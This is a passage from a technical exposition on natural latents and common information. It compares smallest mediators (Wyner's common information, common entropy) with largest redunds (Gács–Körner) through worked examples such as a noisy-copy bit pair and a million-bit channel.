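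So far Alice and Bob have assigned the same probabilities to the observables, but two agents who learned from different data will rarely agree so exactly. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* uses a million-bit channel to show that predictions that differ only slightly in KL divergence do not always lead to slightly different natural latents.

Let P0 be the joint distribution of the input and output strings if the channel copies perfectly, and Q0 their distribution if the two are unrelated. The two agents' distributions are mixtures of these:

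P = (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰) P0 + 2⁻⁵⁰ Q0

Q = 2⁻⁵⁰ P0 + (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰) Q0

The first agent, whose distribution is P, is almost certain that the strings will match. Each matching pair has a probability of about 2^−1,000,000 under P and is about 2⁵⁰ times less likely under Q, because the second agent, whose distribution is Q, gives the channel only a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance of working. The base-2 logarithm of this ratio is about 50, so D(P‖Q) is about 50 bits. The second agent is almost certain that the strings will not match. Each mismatched pair has a probability of about 2^−2,000,000 under Q and is about 2⁵⁰ times less likely under P, so D(Q‖P) is also about 50 bits.

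Similarly, the error of each agent's own latent is about a million bits multiplied by the 2⁻⁵⁰ chance that the agent is wrong about the channel. Since a million is about 2²⁰, this comes to about 2⁻³⁰ bits.

Larger channels make the mismatch more extreme. If the strings have N bits and each agent gives the other's view a probability of 2^−M, the divergence is about M bits, the errors are about N × 2^−M bits, and the latents differ by N bits. If N = 2^(M/2), the errors shrink towards zero as M grows, while the difference between the latents grows exponentially with the divergence. For M = 100, the latents differ by about 10¹⁵ bits.

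None of this contradicts the theorem. Under P, the constant's mediation error is about a million bits, so the theorem allows X1 to contain about a million bits that the constant lacks. The theorem's bound under one agent's distribution does not carry over to the other's.

### A latent that suits both agents

In this example, though, a slightly more elaborate latent works for both agents. Its value is the common string if the input and output match, and "no match" otherwise. The next table compares this match latent with the two simpler ones, and includes a neutral observer who thinks the channel is equally likely to be working or broken. The figures are approximate deterministic total errors in bits, which readers can calculate from the two mixtures.

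| Latent | First agent | Neutral observer | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 10⁻⁹ |
| The input X1 | 10⁻⁹ | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| The match latent | 10⁻¹³ | 2 | 10⁻¹³ |

The match latent does well because either string alone reveals its value, except for whether the strings match. That leaves at most 1 bit of uncertainty for each observable, however long the strings are. The latent is also close to each agent's simpler one, about a billionth of a bit from X1 under P and from the constant under Q.

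The counterexample is therefore an extreme case of disagreement about rare values. For the second agent, the constant and the match latent differ only if the channel works, which has a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, so the difference has almost no effect on that agent's errors. The first agent thinks the same event is almost certain, so the difference matters a great deal to it. If both used the match latent, they would agree on what each of its values meant and disagree only about how often each would occur.

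Two agents' natural latents can also differ widely when their distributions diverge by much less than 50 bits. Suppose a third agent gives the channel a one-in-a-thousand chance of working. The KL divergence between the second and third agents' distributions is about 0.001 bits in one direction and 0.04 bits in the other. A constant is still almost an exact natural latent for the second agent, but for the third it leaves about 1000 bits of dependence unexplained. Under the third agent's distribution, the match latent has a total error of 0.02 bits and an entropy of about 1000 bits. The two agents' natural latents can therefore differ by 1000 bits, although this is only a thousandth of what the channel can carry.

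As in the faulty recording equipment example, one percent noise can leave a constant as the only exact redund. The blog post *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* gives a similar example and describes this as essentially the tiny-mixtures problem. The two problems are only partly alike, because with this kind of noise a good approximate natural latent still exists, so allowing small errors solves the problem. In the million-bit channel example, the agents' latents differ even though small errors are already allowed.

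It seems sensible to want a latent that stays natural when beliefs change. *A Robust Natural Latent Over a Mixed Distribution Is Natural* presents a theorem that if a latent is approximately natural over a mixture of distributions, and remains so when the mixture's weights change, then it is approximately natural over each component. For example, the match latent is natural for every weight between P and Q, and it is natural over both P0 and Q0. The post illustrates the theorem with a weighted average of several models of share prices. If one model only produced random numbers, the average might still appear to track market conditions, but it would stop doing so as that model's weight increased.

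The tiny-mixtures post takes a more general approach with latents made by resampling. When the second agent resamples, the result is usually random noise but has a small chance of containing the actual value of one of the strings. A July 2024 addition to the post proves a limit, for any two distributions, on how much such latents can disagree about what a given value implies for the observables. This limit is proportional to the KL divergence between the distributions, but it also grows with the number of observables, which is why the post calls it mediocre. The limit is most useful when a modeller groups the data into two or three large observables.

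Ordinary learners may not disagree in this way. One commenter on the post doubted that agents trained on somewhat different datasets would differ as P and Q do. Another expected sudden changes of latent at some points, but would be more comfortable if such points were rare.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves a related result for neural networks. For a particular class of models, a small KL divergence between two models does not guarantee that they represent their inputs similarly, and even models arbitrarily close to the best possible fit can have completely dissimilar representations. The paper also defines another distance between distributions and proves that when this distance is small, the representations are similar up to an invertible linear transformation. This supports the suggestion that KL divergence is the wrong measure of closeness,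 although the theorem is about networks' internal representations, not natural latents. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, trained models with similarly good performance sometimes had dissimilar representations.

### Shared data in place of shared probabilities

A different response is to do without probability distributions. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* restates the theory for two Solomonoff inductors, idealised reasoners that consider every computer program that could have produced their data and favour the shorter ones. The observables are now actual strings of data, x1, ..., xn. Kolmogorov complexity K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x, replaces entropy. K(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x.

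A latent is now a string Λ that forms part of a description of the data. Λ satisfies mediation if a fixed computer can reconstruct each xi from Λ and a separate string φi, and the total length of Λ, φ1, ..., φn is within ε bits of the shortest possible. A string Λ′ satisfies redundancy if, for each xi, it is the first part of a description of xi alone that is within ε′ bits of the shortest possible.

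For example, suppose two strings, each of a million random bits, share their first 600,000 bits and are otherwise unrelated. Let Λ be the shared part. Describing both strings takes 600,000 bits for Λ and 400,000 for each remainder, or 1.4 million in all, and no description can be much shorter. Λ followed by either string's remainder is also a shortest description of that string. Λ is therefore a natural latent. If Λ contained only the first 500,000 bits, it would still satisfy redundancy, but the joint description would be 100,000 bits too long because it would include the other shared bits twice.

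The main theorem has the same form as before. If Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies redundancy, then

K(Λ′|Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x)),

where the O stands for an unspecified constant factor. A short program can therefore compute Λ′ from Λ. If both strings satisfy both conditions, short programs can translate in either direction. The logarithmic term covers bookkeeping, such as recording where one string ends and the next begins, and for a few million bits of data the logarithm is about 20.

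This helps with the million-bit channel because the inductors choose their latents after seeing the data. If the input and output strings match, an inductor whose prior strongly favors a broken channel might need 50 extra bits to specify that the channel works, but this saves a million bits because the description then includes the string only once. Both inductors will therefore put the common string in their latent. If the strings are unrelated, both will leave the latent almost empty. The post notes that differences between the inductors' computers can be added to ε and ε′ as the extra bits needed to simulate one on the other. A difference of 50 bits in starting assumptions thus adds on the order of 50 bits to the bound, instead of a million.

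The post uses the theorem to explain how strangers can agree on a category from very few examples. A customer in a foreign bar points to an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those. The bartender points to a drawing on the menu to check, the customer agrees, and the expected drink arrives. If the bartender classified drinks by alcohol content and the customer by colour, the customer might have pointed at a blue drink and received a pink one. The two cannot exchange enough examples to learn each other's categories from scratch, so they need a Schelling point, a solution each can expect the other to choose without discussion.

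In the proposed solution, the customer and bartender each sort the drinks into groups so that each group has a natural latent and drinks in different groups share no information. With eight drinks, drinks 1, 2, 5 and 7 might form one group, 3 and 4 another, and 6 and 8 a third. If such a sorting exists, it is unique, because any two drinks that share information must go in the same group. The theorem then ensures that the customer's and bartender's latents for each group are nearly isomorphic. When the customer points at drink 7, the bartender can make another from the same group.

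The sorting is clearly unique when drinks in different groups are exactly independent, but the post does not analyse the case where they are only approximately independent. Nearly all drinks share something, if only that they are liquids in containers. The post answers that both parties already know such things and can leave them out of the comparison. They must then also agree on this background knowledge, and the post suggests that natural latents could help with that too.

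One commenter pointed out that the post lacks rigorous examples of natural latents of this kind, and suggested making some by feeding random strings into a fixed, complex program. The commenter also argued that people's categories depend partly on what they care about. For example, a customer with an allergy may classify drinks by an ingredient that hardly affects the length of a description.

The inductors also have to see the same drinks, which the post calls its most egregious simplification. This means they need the same data, already divided into the same pieces, though they no longer need to agree on probabilities.

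This version also doesn't remove the disagreement found in the noisy-copy pair. Suppose one string is a million random bits and the other is a copy with 11% of the bits flipped. An empty latent makes the joint description about 500,000 bits too long, because that description includes the shared information twice. Using the whole first string as the latent gives a short joint description, but makes the description of the second string on its own about 500,000 bits too long. The two latents differ by about a million bits, which the theorem allows because both have errors of about half a million bits.

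## Choosing the smallest mediator

At q = 0.11, the latents X, Y and a constant have almost the same total error for the noisy-copy pair, so a modeller who wants a single latent needs a further rule. One candidate is to keep only what explains the dependence between the observables. This rules out the constant, which explains none of it, so the modeller looks for the smallest mediator. Anything more in a latent is noise or a detail that another modeller may have no reason to include. Until the last few paragraphs, "mediator" means a latent with no mediation error.

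### Minimal sufficient statistics

Statisticians already use a rule of this kind. A statistic is any function of the data. A statistic T(X1) is sufficient for predicting X2 if someone who knows T(X1) learns nothing more about X2 from the rest of X1. For example, if someone flips a coin of unknown bias ten times, the number of heads is as useful for predicting the next ten flips as the full sequence. A sufficient statistic is therefore a mediator that is also a function of X1. A sufficient statistic is minimal if it is a function of every other sufficient statistic.

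For discrete data, a minimal sufficient statistic always exists. We can find it by grouping together the values of X1 that give the same probabilities for X2. The group label is sufficient because every value in a group gives the same probabilities. It is minimal because no sufficient statistic can merge two values that give different probabilities. In the four-by-four table that splits into two blocks, this method groups 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, which gives the block label.

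But the procedure starts from one observable, and starting from the other may give a different mediator. In the noisy-copy pair, the distribution of Y given X = 0 differs from the distribution given X = 1, so the minimal sufficient statistic of X is X itself. Starting from Y gives Y. Neither is a function of the other, and some mediators are not functions of either. When all of these are candidates, "smallest" can mean several things.

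### Three meanings of "smallest"

A mediator Λ is minimal if it is a function of every other mediator. This gives Alice the guarantee she wants, that H(Λ|Λ′) = 0 for any mediator Λ′ another modeller picks.

A minimum mediator is one with the least entropy. Kumar, Li and El Gamal (2014), in *Exact Common Information*, call this least value the common entropy:

G(X1;X2) = min H(Λ), over all mediators Λ.

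The third meaning, which the information theorist Aaron Wyner proposed in 1975, is the least information about the observables. The least value is Wyner's common information:

C(X1;X2) = min I(X1,X2;Λ), over all mediators Λ.

Unlike C, G counts the latent's own randomness, H(Λ|X1,X2). The entropy H(Λ) is the sum of I(X1,X2;Λ) and this randomness, so C cannot exceed G.

Both quantities measure how long a message two people in separate rooms need in order to produce X1 and X2 with the right joint distribution. They receive the same random message and can flip coins of their own, but they cannot talk to each other, so the message is a mediator. Kumar and colleagues showed that producing a single pair exactly takes a message whose average length is between G and G + 1 bits. Wyner showed that for a long series of pairs, C bits per pair are enough if the distribution only has to be approximately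 right.

If the latent must be a function of the observables, it has no randomness of its own, so its entropy equals its information about them. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, write the least entropy of such a mediator as G_f. The quantities always come in the same order:

I(X1;X2) ≤ C ≤ G ≤ G_f.

The first inequality holds because a latent that explains all the dependence between the observables must contain at least as much information about them as they share. When an exact natural latent exists, all four quantities equal its entropy. In the block example, all four are 1 bit, and the block label is the smallest mediator in every sense.

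### When a minimal mediator exists

With two observables, an exact minimal mediator exists only if an exact natural latent does. X1 and X2 are themselves mediators, so a minimal mediator Λ must be a function of each, which makes it a redund. Λ is also a mediator, so it is a natural latent. Conversely, any natural latent is a minimal mediator, because a mediator determines every redund.

Wentworth and Lorell use this argument to show that only a natural latent can give Alice her guarantee. The argument also holds approximately. If every other mediator determines Λ to within ε bits, then X1 and X2 each do too, so each of Λ's deterministic redundancy errors is at most ε. Conversely, if Λ is a mediator whose redundancy errors add up to δ bits, the theorem on mediators and redunds implies that every other mediator determines Λ to within δ bits. Looking for a nearly minimal mediator is therefore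 the same as looking for an exact mediator that is nearly natural, so minimality doesn't help when no good natural latent exists.

The result changes slightly with three or more observables, because X1 alone no longer explains the dependence among the others. However, the list of all observables except one is always a mediator, because once those values are fixed, only one observable can still vary and no dependence remains. A minimal mediator must therefore be a function of every such list, which is the weak form of redundancy.

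Karakasis and Saad describe an example, due to Liu, Xu and Chen, in which the minimal mediator is not a natural latent in the strong sense. Let U, V and T be independent fair coin flips, and let X1 = (U,V), X2 = (V,T) and X3 = (T,U). X1 and X2 are independent given any mediator, and since both contain V, the mediator must determine V. By the same reasoning, it must determine U and T. The triple (U,V,T) is itself a mediator, so it is the minimal one. However, no single observable determines the triple, as the strong sense requires.

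The example also shows that the smallest mediator can grow as a modeller adds observables. Any two of these three observables have a Wyner common information of 1 bit, but all three together have 3 bits. A latent that explains more dependence may have to contain more information, even if none of it is common to all the observables.

### Minimum mediators and minimal mediators

A modeller might hope to avoid the existence problem by looking for a mediator of least entropy (a minimum mediator), since one always exists when the observables have finitely many values. In the blog post *Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs*, Daniel C argues that minimum and minimal mediators are equivalent. If so, minimum mediators are unique up to approximate isomorphism, as minimal ones are.

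The argument takes a minimal mediator M and a minimum mediator Z. Since M is minimal, Z determines it to within ε bits, so H(M|Z) ≤ ε. The uncertainty in the other direction is

H(Z|M) = H(Z) − H(M) + H(M|Z).

Any mediator determines M to within ε bits, so H(M|Z) is at most ε. Z has the least entropy of any mediator, so H(Z) is at most H(M), and H(Z|M) is therefore also at most ε. This makes the two latents nearly isomorphic. Z is also approximately minimal, because any mediator determines M to within ε bits, and therefore Z to within 2ε bits.

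Each step is correct, but the argument assumes that M exists. The proof's heading states this condition ("when minimal mediator exists"), but the post's introduction states the equivalence without it. With two observables, the condition amounts to assuming that a natural latent exists. If no natural latent exists, the argument does not rule out two very different minimum mediators.

The post also describes minimum mediators as much easier to compute, but Kumar and colleagues call the calculation quite difficult in general, because it requires minimising a concave function, which can have many local minima. They give an explicit solution only for a few cases, including any pair of binary observables.

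### The least entropy for the noisy-copy pair

The noisy-copy pair has no exact natural latent, because its table contains no zeros and its two bits are not independent. It therefore has no minimal mediator.

It does have many mediators with two values, which we can call low and high. Let s be the probability that Y is 1 when the latent is low, and t the probability that Y is 1 when it is high. Since X can affect Y only through the latent, the probability that Y is 1 given X must be a weighted average of s and t. That probability is 0.11 when X is 0 and 0.89 when X is 1. So s can be anything from 0 to 0.11 and t anything from 0.89 to 1, in any combination.

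| Latent | s | t | Probability of the high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Skewed bit | 0.11 | 1 | 0.438 |
| Its mirror image | 0 | 0.89 | 0.562 |
| Wyner's bit | 0.058 | 0.942 | 0.5 |

Since Y is 1 half the time, the high value must have probability (0.5 − s)/(t − s). A two-valued latent has the least entropy when its two probabilities are as unequal as possible. This happens when s = 0.11 and t = 1, which gives the high value a probability of 0.39/0.89, or 0.438. For general q, the probability is (1 − 2q)/(2(1 − q)). This latent has an entropy of 0.989 bits, slightly less than the 1 bit of X or Y.

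The latent "both are 1" has a small mediation error. The skewed bit removes that error by taking the low value in a random 1.5% of the cases in which X and Y are both 1, and otherwise matches that latent. Given the low value, X and Y are independent, and each is 1 with probability 0.11. Given the high value, both are always 1.

Kumar and colleagues prove that no mediator with more than two values has less entropy than the best two-valued one. They first show that in a mediator of least entropy, no two values can leave the same set of outcomes possible for Y. If two values did, a modeller could lower the entropy by moving the two values' predictions for Y further apart and making the values' probabilities more unequal. Y has only three possible sets of outcomes (0 only, 1 only, or either), so a mediator of least entropy has at most three values. They then check the three-valued cases and find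 that two values are enough. One of these cases has a value for "certainly both 0", one for "certainly both 1" and one for everything else. Its symmetric version has an entropy of 1.54 bits.

The common entropy of the pair is therefore 0.989 bits, but two different latents attain it, so the least-entropy rule has replaced the tie between X and Y with another tie. More data cannot break this new tie, because it comes from the same symmetry as the one between "both are 0" and "both are 1". Someone who knows one of the latents still has 0.427 bits of uncertainty about the other.

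Daniel C's argument also gives a lower bound on how far this pair is from having a minimal mediator. If some mediator were minimal to within ε bits, each skewed bit would leave at most 2ε bits of uncertainty about the other. Given the uncertainty they actually leave, ε must be at least 0.21 bits. The tie matters less when there is less noise. At q = 0.01, each skewed bit leaves only 0.07 bits of uncertainty about the other, and both are almost copies of X.

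### The least information for the noisy-copy pair

Wyner's rule selects a different latent. Imagine a hidden fair bit that two separate channels copy, one producing X and the other producing Y. Each channel flips the bit with probability a, so X and Y disagree when exactly one channel makes an error, which has probability 2a(1 − a). Setting this equal to q gives

a = (1 − √(1 − 2q))/2,

which is 0.058 when q = 0.11. Wyner proved that no mediator has less information about the pair than this hidden bit. If h(p) is the entropy of a bit that is 1 with probability p, the information is

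C(X;Y) = 1 + h(q) − 2h(a) = 1 + 0.500 − 0.642 = 0.858 bits.

The hidden bit is not a function of X and Y. When X and Y agree, it matches them 99.6% of the time, and when they differ, it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Its entropy is 1 bit, so the least-entropy rule would rank it below the skewed bit. Unlike X, it has the same statistical relationship to both observables, and unlike the skewed bit, it is symmetric between 0 and 1.

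Wyner's rule also has a simple connection with the stochastic errors. The redundancy error I(Λ;Y|X) equals I(X,Y;Λ) − I(X;Λ), and the other one has the same form with X and Y exchanged. Karakasis and Saad note that every mediator satisfies

I(X,Y;Λ) = I(X;Λ) + I(Y;Λ) − I(X;Y).

Adding the two errors and substituting this identity gives

stochastic total error = I(X,Y;Λ) − I(X;Y).

The data fix the last term, so minimising a mediator's information about the observables also minimises its stochastic total error. In this sense, Wyner's bit is the exact mediator closest to being natural. The deterministic errors give a different ranking, as the following figures (in bits) show.

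| Mediator | Entropy | Information about X and Y | Deterministic total error | Stochastic total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X or Y | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Either skewed bit | 0.989 | 0.938 | 0.540 | 0.438 |
| Wyner's bit | 1.000 | 0.858 | 0.642 | 0.358 |

Of the three, X has the lowest deterministic total error and the highest stochastic total error. Modellers who use different versions of redundancy will therefore disagree about which mediator is best, even when they agree on the data.

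The figures also conflict with Daniel C's suggestion in his post that lowering a mediator's entropy, while keeping mediation exact, reduces its redundancy errors. Moving from X to a skewed bit lowers the entropy by 0.011 bits but raises the sum of the deterministic errors by 0.040. The skewed bit is easier to determine from Y than X is, but X does not determine it exactly.

### Larger data sets

The least-entropy rule can also mix unrelated parts of the data. Kumar and colleagues give the example of two bits, X and Y, that are never both 1, with the other three combinations equally likely. Their common entropy is 0.918 bits, which X and Y each attain. Suppose there are two independent copies of this pair, (X1,Y1) and (X2,Y2), with the two X bits as one observable and the two Y bits as the other. Separate minimum mediators for the two copies would have a total entropy of 1.837 bits.

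A joint mediator for both pairs can have an entropy of 1.753 bits. One of its values means that both Y bits are 0, which has probability 4/9. Another means that both X bits are 0 but the Y bits are not both 0, which has probability 3/9. Two more values cover the two remaining outcomes, each with probability 1/9. This mediator has less entropy than separate mediators for the two pairs, but it mixes independent pairs, so a modeller who studied them separately would not find it. Wyner's common information is additive over independent pairs, so combining them brings no such saving.

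Batching can reduce the entropy per pair, so Kumar and colleagues asked whether the amount needed for exact generation always falls to Wyner's figure as batches grow. They proved that it does for one source, in which Y is either a perfect copy of X or a blank. Yu and Tan later determined the limit for the noisy-copy pair in *On Exact and ∞-Rényi Common Informations* (2018). This limit is strictly larger than Wyner's figure, according to their monograph *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022). Least entropy and least information therefore remain different standards even in the limit of large batches.

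Extra observables can help to single out Wyner's bit. Suppose any number of separate channels copy the same hidden bit, all with the same error rate. *Wyner's Common Information* (2013) proves that no mediator carries less information about the copies than the hidden bit, even if the bit is not fair. With three noisy copies, a theorem by Joseph Kruskal, which Karakasis and Saad discuss, implies that only one two-valued mediator exists, apart from the names of its values, so the third copy rules out the skewed bits. However, the theorem only compares latents with the same number of values, and there is no general guarantee that Wyner's rule gives a unique answer.

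The least-information rule is more practical for continuous observables, because every continuous latent has infinite entropy, so the least-entropy rule can't rank them. If X and Y follow a joint Gaussian distribution with correlation ρ between 0 and 1, Wyner's common information is ½ log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)). A hidden Gaussian variable attains this value when X and Y are each that variable plus independent noise. At ρ = 0.9, the latent has 2.12 bits of information about the observables, which share 1.20 bits. The difference, log₂(1 + ρ), is the latent's stochastic total error. As the correlation approaches 1, this error approaches 1 bit, or half a bit for each observable. The limit is the same for two large batches of instrument readings.

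### The cost of exact mediation

Requiring exact mediation can make even the smallest mediator surprisingly large. At q = 0.49, the two bits of the noisy-copy pair are almost independent and share only 0.0003 bits of information. Yet Wyner's bit has 0.029 bits of information about them, and a skewed bit has an entropy of 0.139 bits.

If the latent must be a function of the observables, its minimum entropy is one bit. Such a latent sorts the four joint outcomes into groups, and X and Y must be independent within each group. This rules out any group that contains all four outcomes, three outcomes, or two outcomes that differ in both bits. The coarsest groupings left are by the value of X or by the value of Y, however weak the dependence between them.

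A modeller would normally accept a constant in this case and ignore the remaining dependence. To allow this, the 2022 monograph describes a relaxed version of Wyner's common information, which minimises I(X,Y;Λ) over all latents whose mediation error is at most δ. With δ = 0.001, a constant qualifies at q = 0.49 and has no information about the observables.

At q = 0.11, a constant, which contains no information, qualifies only if the tolerance δ is at least 0.5001 bits. With δ = 0, the same rule selects Wyner's bit, which contains 0.858 bits of information. The smallest acceptable latent therefore depends on δ, which the modeller must choose on other grounds.

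## Choosing the largest redund

A modeller can choose the largest redund, which keeps everything that each observable reveals on its own, instead of the smallest mediator, which keeps only what is needed to explain the dependence between the observables. Two people who see different parts of the data can each work out a redund's value and will always agree on it, so a larger redund gives them more to agree about.

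Karakasis and Saad give the example of two camera systems, from different manufacturers, that label the objects passing through an intersection. Where one system uses the label "car", the other uses "sedan" or "SUV". A third system has to translate both sets of labels into a common set. It could label everything "object", but that would give no information. The finest labels on which the two systems always agree are "light vehicle", "heavy vehicle" and "person".

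### Combining exact redunds

A redund is maximal if it determines every other redund, and maximum if no other redund has more entropy. For exact redunds the two come to the same thing, as Daniel C proves in a few lines. Let Z be a maximum redund and Λ any other redund. Each observable determines both, so it also determines the pair (Z,Λ), which is therefore a redund too. Since no redund has more entropy than Z,

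H(Z) ≥ H(Z,Λ) = H(Z) + H(Λ|Z).

H(Λ|Z) must then be zero, so Z determines Λ.

A maximum redund always exists when the observables have finitely many values, because there are only finitely many ways to group those values. It is also unique up to renaming, since any two maximal redunds determine each other. Smallest mediators have no such guarantee, because what two mediators have in common need not be a mediator. In the noisy-copy pair, for example, X and Y are both mediators, but they have only a constant in common, and a constant does not mediate between them.

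### Finding the largest redund in the table

We can construct the largest redund from the table of joint probabilities. We start with any row and add every column in which that row has a nonzero cell. We then add every row that has a nonzero cell in one of those columns, and continue until nothing new appears. These rows and columns form a connected component. A redund must have the same value throughout a component, because each nonzero cell is a pair of values that can occur together, and both observables must then give the same value for the redund. The label of the component is also a redund, so it is the largest one.

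In the four-by-four table that splits into two blocks, we start from row 1, add columns 1 and 2, then add row 2, and find nothing more to add. The largest redund is the block label.

Peter Gács and János Körner studied the entropy of the component label in 1973, and it is now known as the Gács–Körner common information. Allowing the latent some randomness of its own doesn't increase what it can reveal about the observables. *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, a blog post that offers a prize for extending this result to approximate redunds, explains why. If a stochastic latent has no redundancy error, its distribution given X1 must equal its distribution given X2 for every pair of values that can occur. The distribution is therefore the same throughout a component, so the component label contains everything the latent reveals about the data.

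The largest redund need not be a mediator. Suppose X1 and X2 each contain the same fair bit, and each also contains one variable from a separate noisy-copy pair with q = 0.11. The largest redund is the shared bit, which leaves the half bit of dependence within the noisy pair unexplained.

Adding observables can only shrink the largest redund, since each new observable must also determine it. In the earlier example with X1 = (U,V), X2 = (V,T) and X3 = (T,U), any two observables have one bit in common, but the only redund for all three is a constant. Adding the third observable makes the smallest mediator larger.

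### A single nonzero cell

The construction depends only on which cells of the table are zero, so a tiny probability in a cell that was zero can ruin it. Suppose that once in a million draws from the block table, X1 is 1 and X2 is 4. This cell joins the two blocks, so the largest redund becomes a constant and carries 0 bits instead of 1. The block that X1 falls in is still an almost perfect redund, because X2 leaves only about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty about it.

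More information can be lost in the same way. If X2 is an exact copy of a whole number from 1 to 1024, with all values equally likely, the largest redund contains 10 bits. If the copy is even occasionally one too high, 1 becomes connected to 2, 2 to 3, and so on up to 1024, and the largest redund contains no information. At the intersection, the common labels would merge into the single label "object" if the two systems occasionally disagreed about whether something was a light vehicle, a heavy vehicle or a person.

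*An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) points out that Gács–Körner common information is discontinuous, while Wyner's common information, which measures the smallest mediator, is continuous.

The discontinuity also makes the quantity hard to estimate from data. A sample of 1000 pairs has about a 90% chance of missing a cell whose probability is one in 10,000, so a modeller may see two components where there is only one. The error can be much larger if the observables have many possible values. If no value appears twice in the sample, each of the 1000 pairs looks like a separate component, and the apparent common information is about 10 bits even if the observables are independent.

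Karakasis and Saad describe a test by Hans Witsenhausen that also works for continuous observables. It uses the maximal correlation, which is the highest correlation possible between a function of X1 and a function of X2. Under mild conditions, a non-constant redund exists only if the maximal correlation is exactly 1. For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the maximal correlation is |ρ|, so their largest redund is a constant even at ρ = 0.999.

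### Long series of observations

Gács and Körner proved that two people can't extract more by working with long series of pairs and accepting a small chance of disagreement. If that chance must approach zero as the series grows, the two people can extract no more per pair than the entropy of the component label, which is zero for noisy copies of a bit. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) explains that highly correlated variables can have nothing explicitly in common. They have something in common in this sense only when both contain an exact copy of the same component.

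Allowing a fixed chance of disagreement, such as 10%, makes no difference if one measures common information by the number of values it can take, as Gács and Körner did. It does if one uses entropy instead, according to *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*. For example, suppose the first person reports the whole of X's series in a tenth of cases and "nothing" otherwise, while the second always reports "nothing". They agree 90% of the time, but the first person's report has an entropy of about 0.1 bits per pair. This information is useless to them because it appears only when they disagree.

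### A fixed tolerance

In the block table with one stray cell, allowing redunds a small error, such as 0.001 bits, would restore the block label. But the proof that a largest redund determines all the others no longer holds once errors are allowed. If Λ and Λ′ each have a redundancy error just within the tolerance, the pair (Λ,Λ′) may have up to twice that error, so it may not count as a redund.

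Suppose X1 consists of 100 independent fair bits, and X2 is a copy in which each bit has a 0.001 chance of being flipped. A latent that records one bit of X1 has no redundancy error for X1 and an error of 0.0114 bits for X2. Errors for separate bits add. Suppose also that the latent must be a list of whole bits from X1, and that the modeller allows the two redundancy errors to total at most 0.05 bits. The possibilities are then as follows.

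| Bits recorded | Entropy | Sum of redundancy errors | Within 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0114 | Yes |
| 4 | 4 | 0.0456 | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | 0.0570 | No |
| 100 | 100 | 1.1408 | No |

A qualifying latent can contain any 4 of the 100 bits but no more, so 3,921,225 latents tie for largest. Two modellers who each chose one at random would have no bits in common about 85% of the time, and knowing one latent would then give no information about the other. The 100 positions are interchangeable, so this is another tie from symmetry, which more data can't break.

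Latents that are not lists of whole bits can use up the rest of the tolerance. For instance, a modeller could record 4 bits and add a fifth only for 6 of the 16 values those bits can take. This latent has an entropy of 4.375 bits and an error of 0.0499. It is slightly larger, but the modeller still has to choose which bits to include, so many options remain equally good.

None of these latents is close to natural. Recording 4 bits leaves about 95 of the 98.9 bits of shared information unexplained. Recording all 100 bits explains all of it with an error of only 1.14 bits, but that exceeds the tolerance. Raising the tolerance to 1.15 bits would admit the full list, but intermediate tolerances produce even more ties. At a tolerance of 0.575 bits, any 50 of the 100 bits qualify, which gives about 10²⁹ choices.

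### A tolerance relative to entropy

The full list has a larger error than a single bit only because it contains more information. One commenter on the bounty post therefore suggested allowing a redund more unshared information if it also contains more shared information. A simple version limits the redundancy errors to a fixed fraction of the latent's entropy.

This works for the 100 noisy copies. Each bit has an error of 1.14% of its entropy, and so does any list of them. With a limit of 1.2%, all 100 bits qualify, so there is only one largest list. With a limit of 1.1%, no bits qualify and only a constant remains.

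The repair fails when some bits are noisier than others. Suppose X1 and X2 share 10 bits exactly, and also contain 100 pairs of noisy copies with q = 0.11. Let the error limit be 10% of the latent's entropy. The 10 exact bits have no error. Adding one noisy bit gives an error of 0.5 bits out of 11, or 4.5%. Adding two gives 8.3%, and adding three gives 11.5%. The largest list therefore contains the 10 exact bits and any 2 of the 100 noisy ones, which can be chosen in 4950 ways.

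A noisy bit alone would fail the test, with an error of 50%. It qualifies here because the exact bits raise the entropy without raising the error. The same tolerance could admit a bit that X2 contains no information about, since 1 bit of error out of 11 is 9.1%. A rule that maximises entropy will use as much of the error tolerance as it can, whether or not the extra information is useful. Limiting the error in each part of the latent separately would avoid this, but would require a rule for dividing the latent into parts.

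### Other relaxations

Information theorists have also relaxed the Gács–Körner definition. Salamatian and colleagues, whose work Karakasis and Saad describe, look for a function f of X1 that satisfies H(f(X1)|X2) ≤ δ. Setting δ to zero gives the original definition. They wanted to compress two related sources separately without sending the common part twice. Ties between choices of f matter little for compression, because each tied choice saves the same amount, but they do matter to someone who wants to know which concept two modellers will share. The 100-bit example is a case of this relaxation with δ = 0.05.

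Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, in *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (2023), allow the latent to be random. They require its probabilities given X1 to equal its probabilities given X2 for every pair that can occur, and then maximise its information about either observable. For discrete data, exact equality brings back the original problem, since the probabilities must again be the same throughout each component. Their method differs in practice because they train a neural network to compress the data into a random code, and training penalises differences between the two sets of probabilities but does not forbid them. This lets the method work with images and other continuous data, but the modeller must choose the strength of the penalty, which acts as a tolerance.

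### Do approximate maximal redunds exist?

The bounty post asks for a theorem that would avoid this choice. The conjecture is that some latent Ω contains nearly everything that any redund with stochastic errors of at most ε reveals about the observables. Ω should itself be a redund and nearly a function of the observables. Its errors as a redund, and the information it misses from each of the others, should be at most a small multiple of ε. The post suggests that a multiple of 2 or 3 would be good enough.

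If a good natural latent exists, then by the theorem on mediators and redunds it nearly determines every redund with small errors, so it can serve as Ω. The conjecture concerns the harder case of observables that may have no natural latent.

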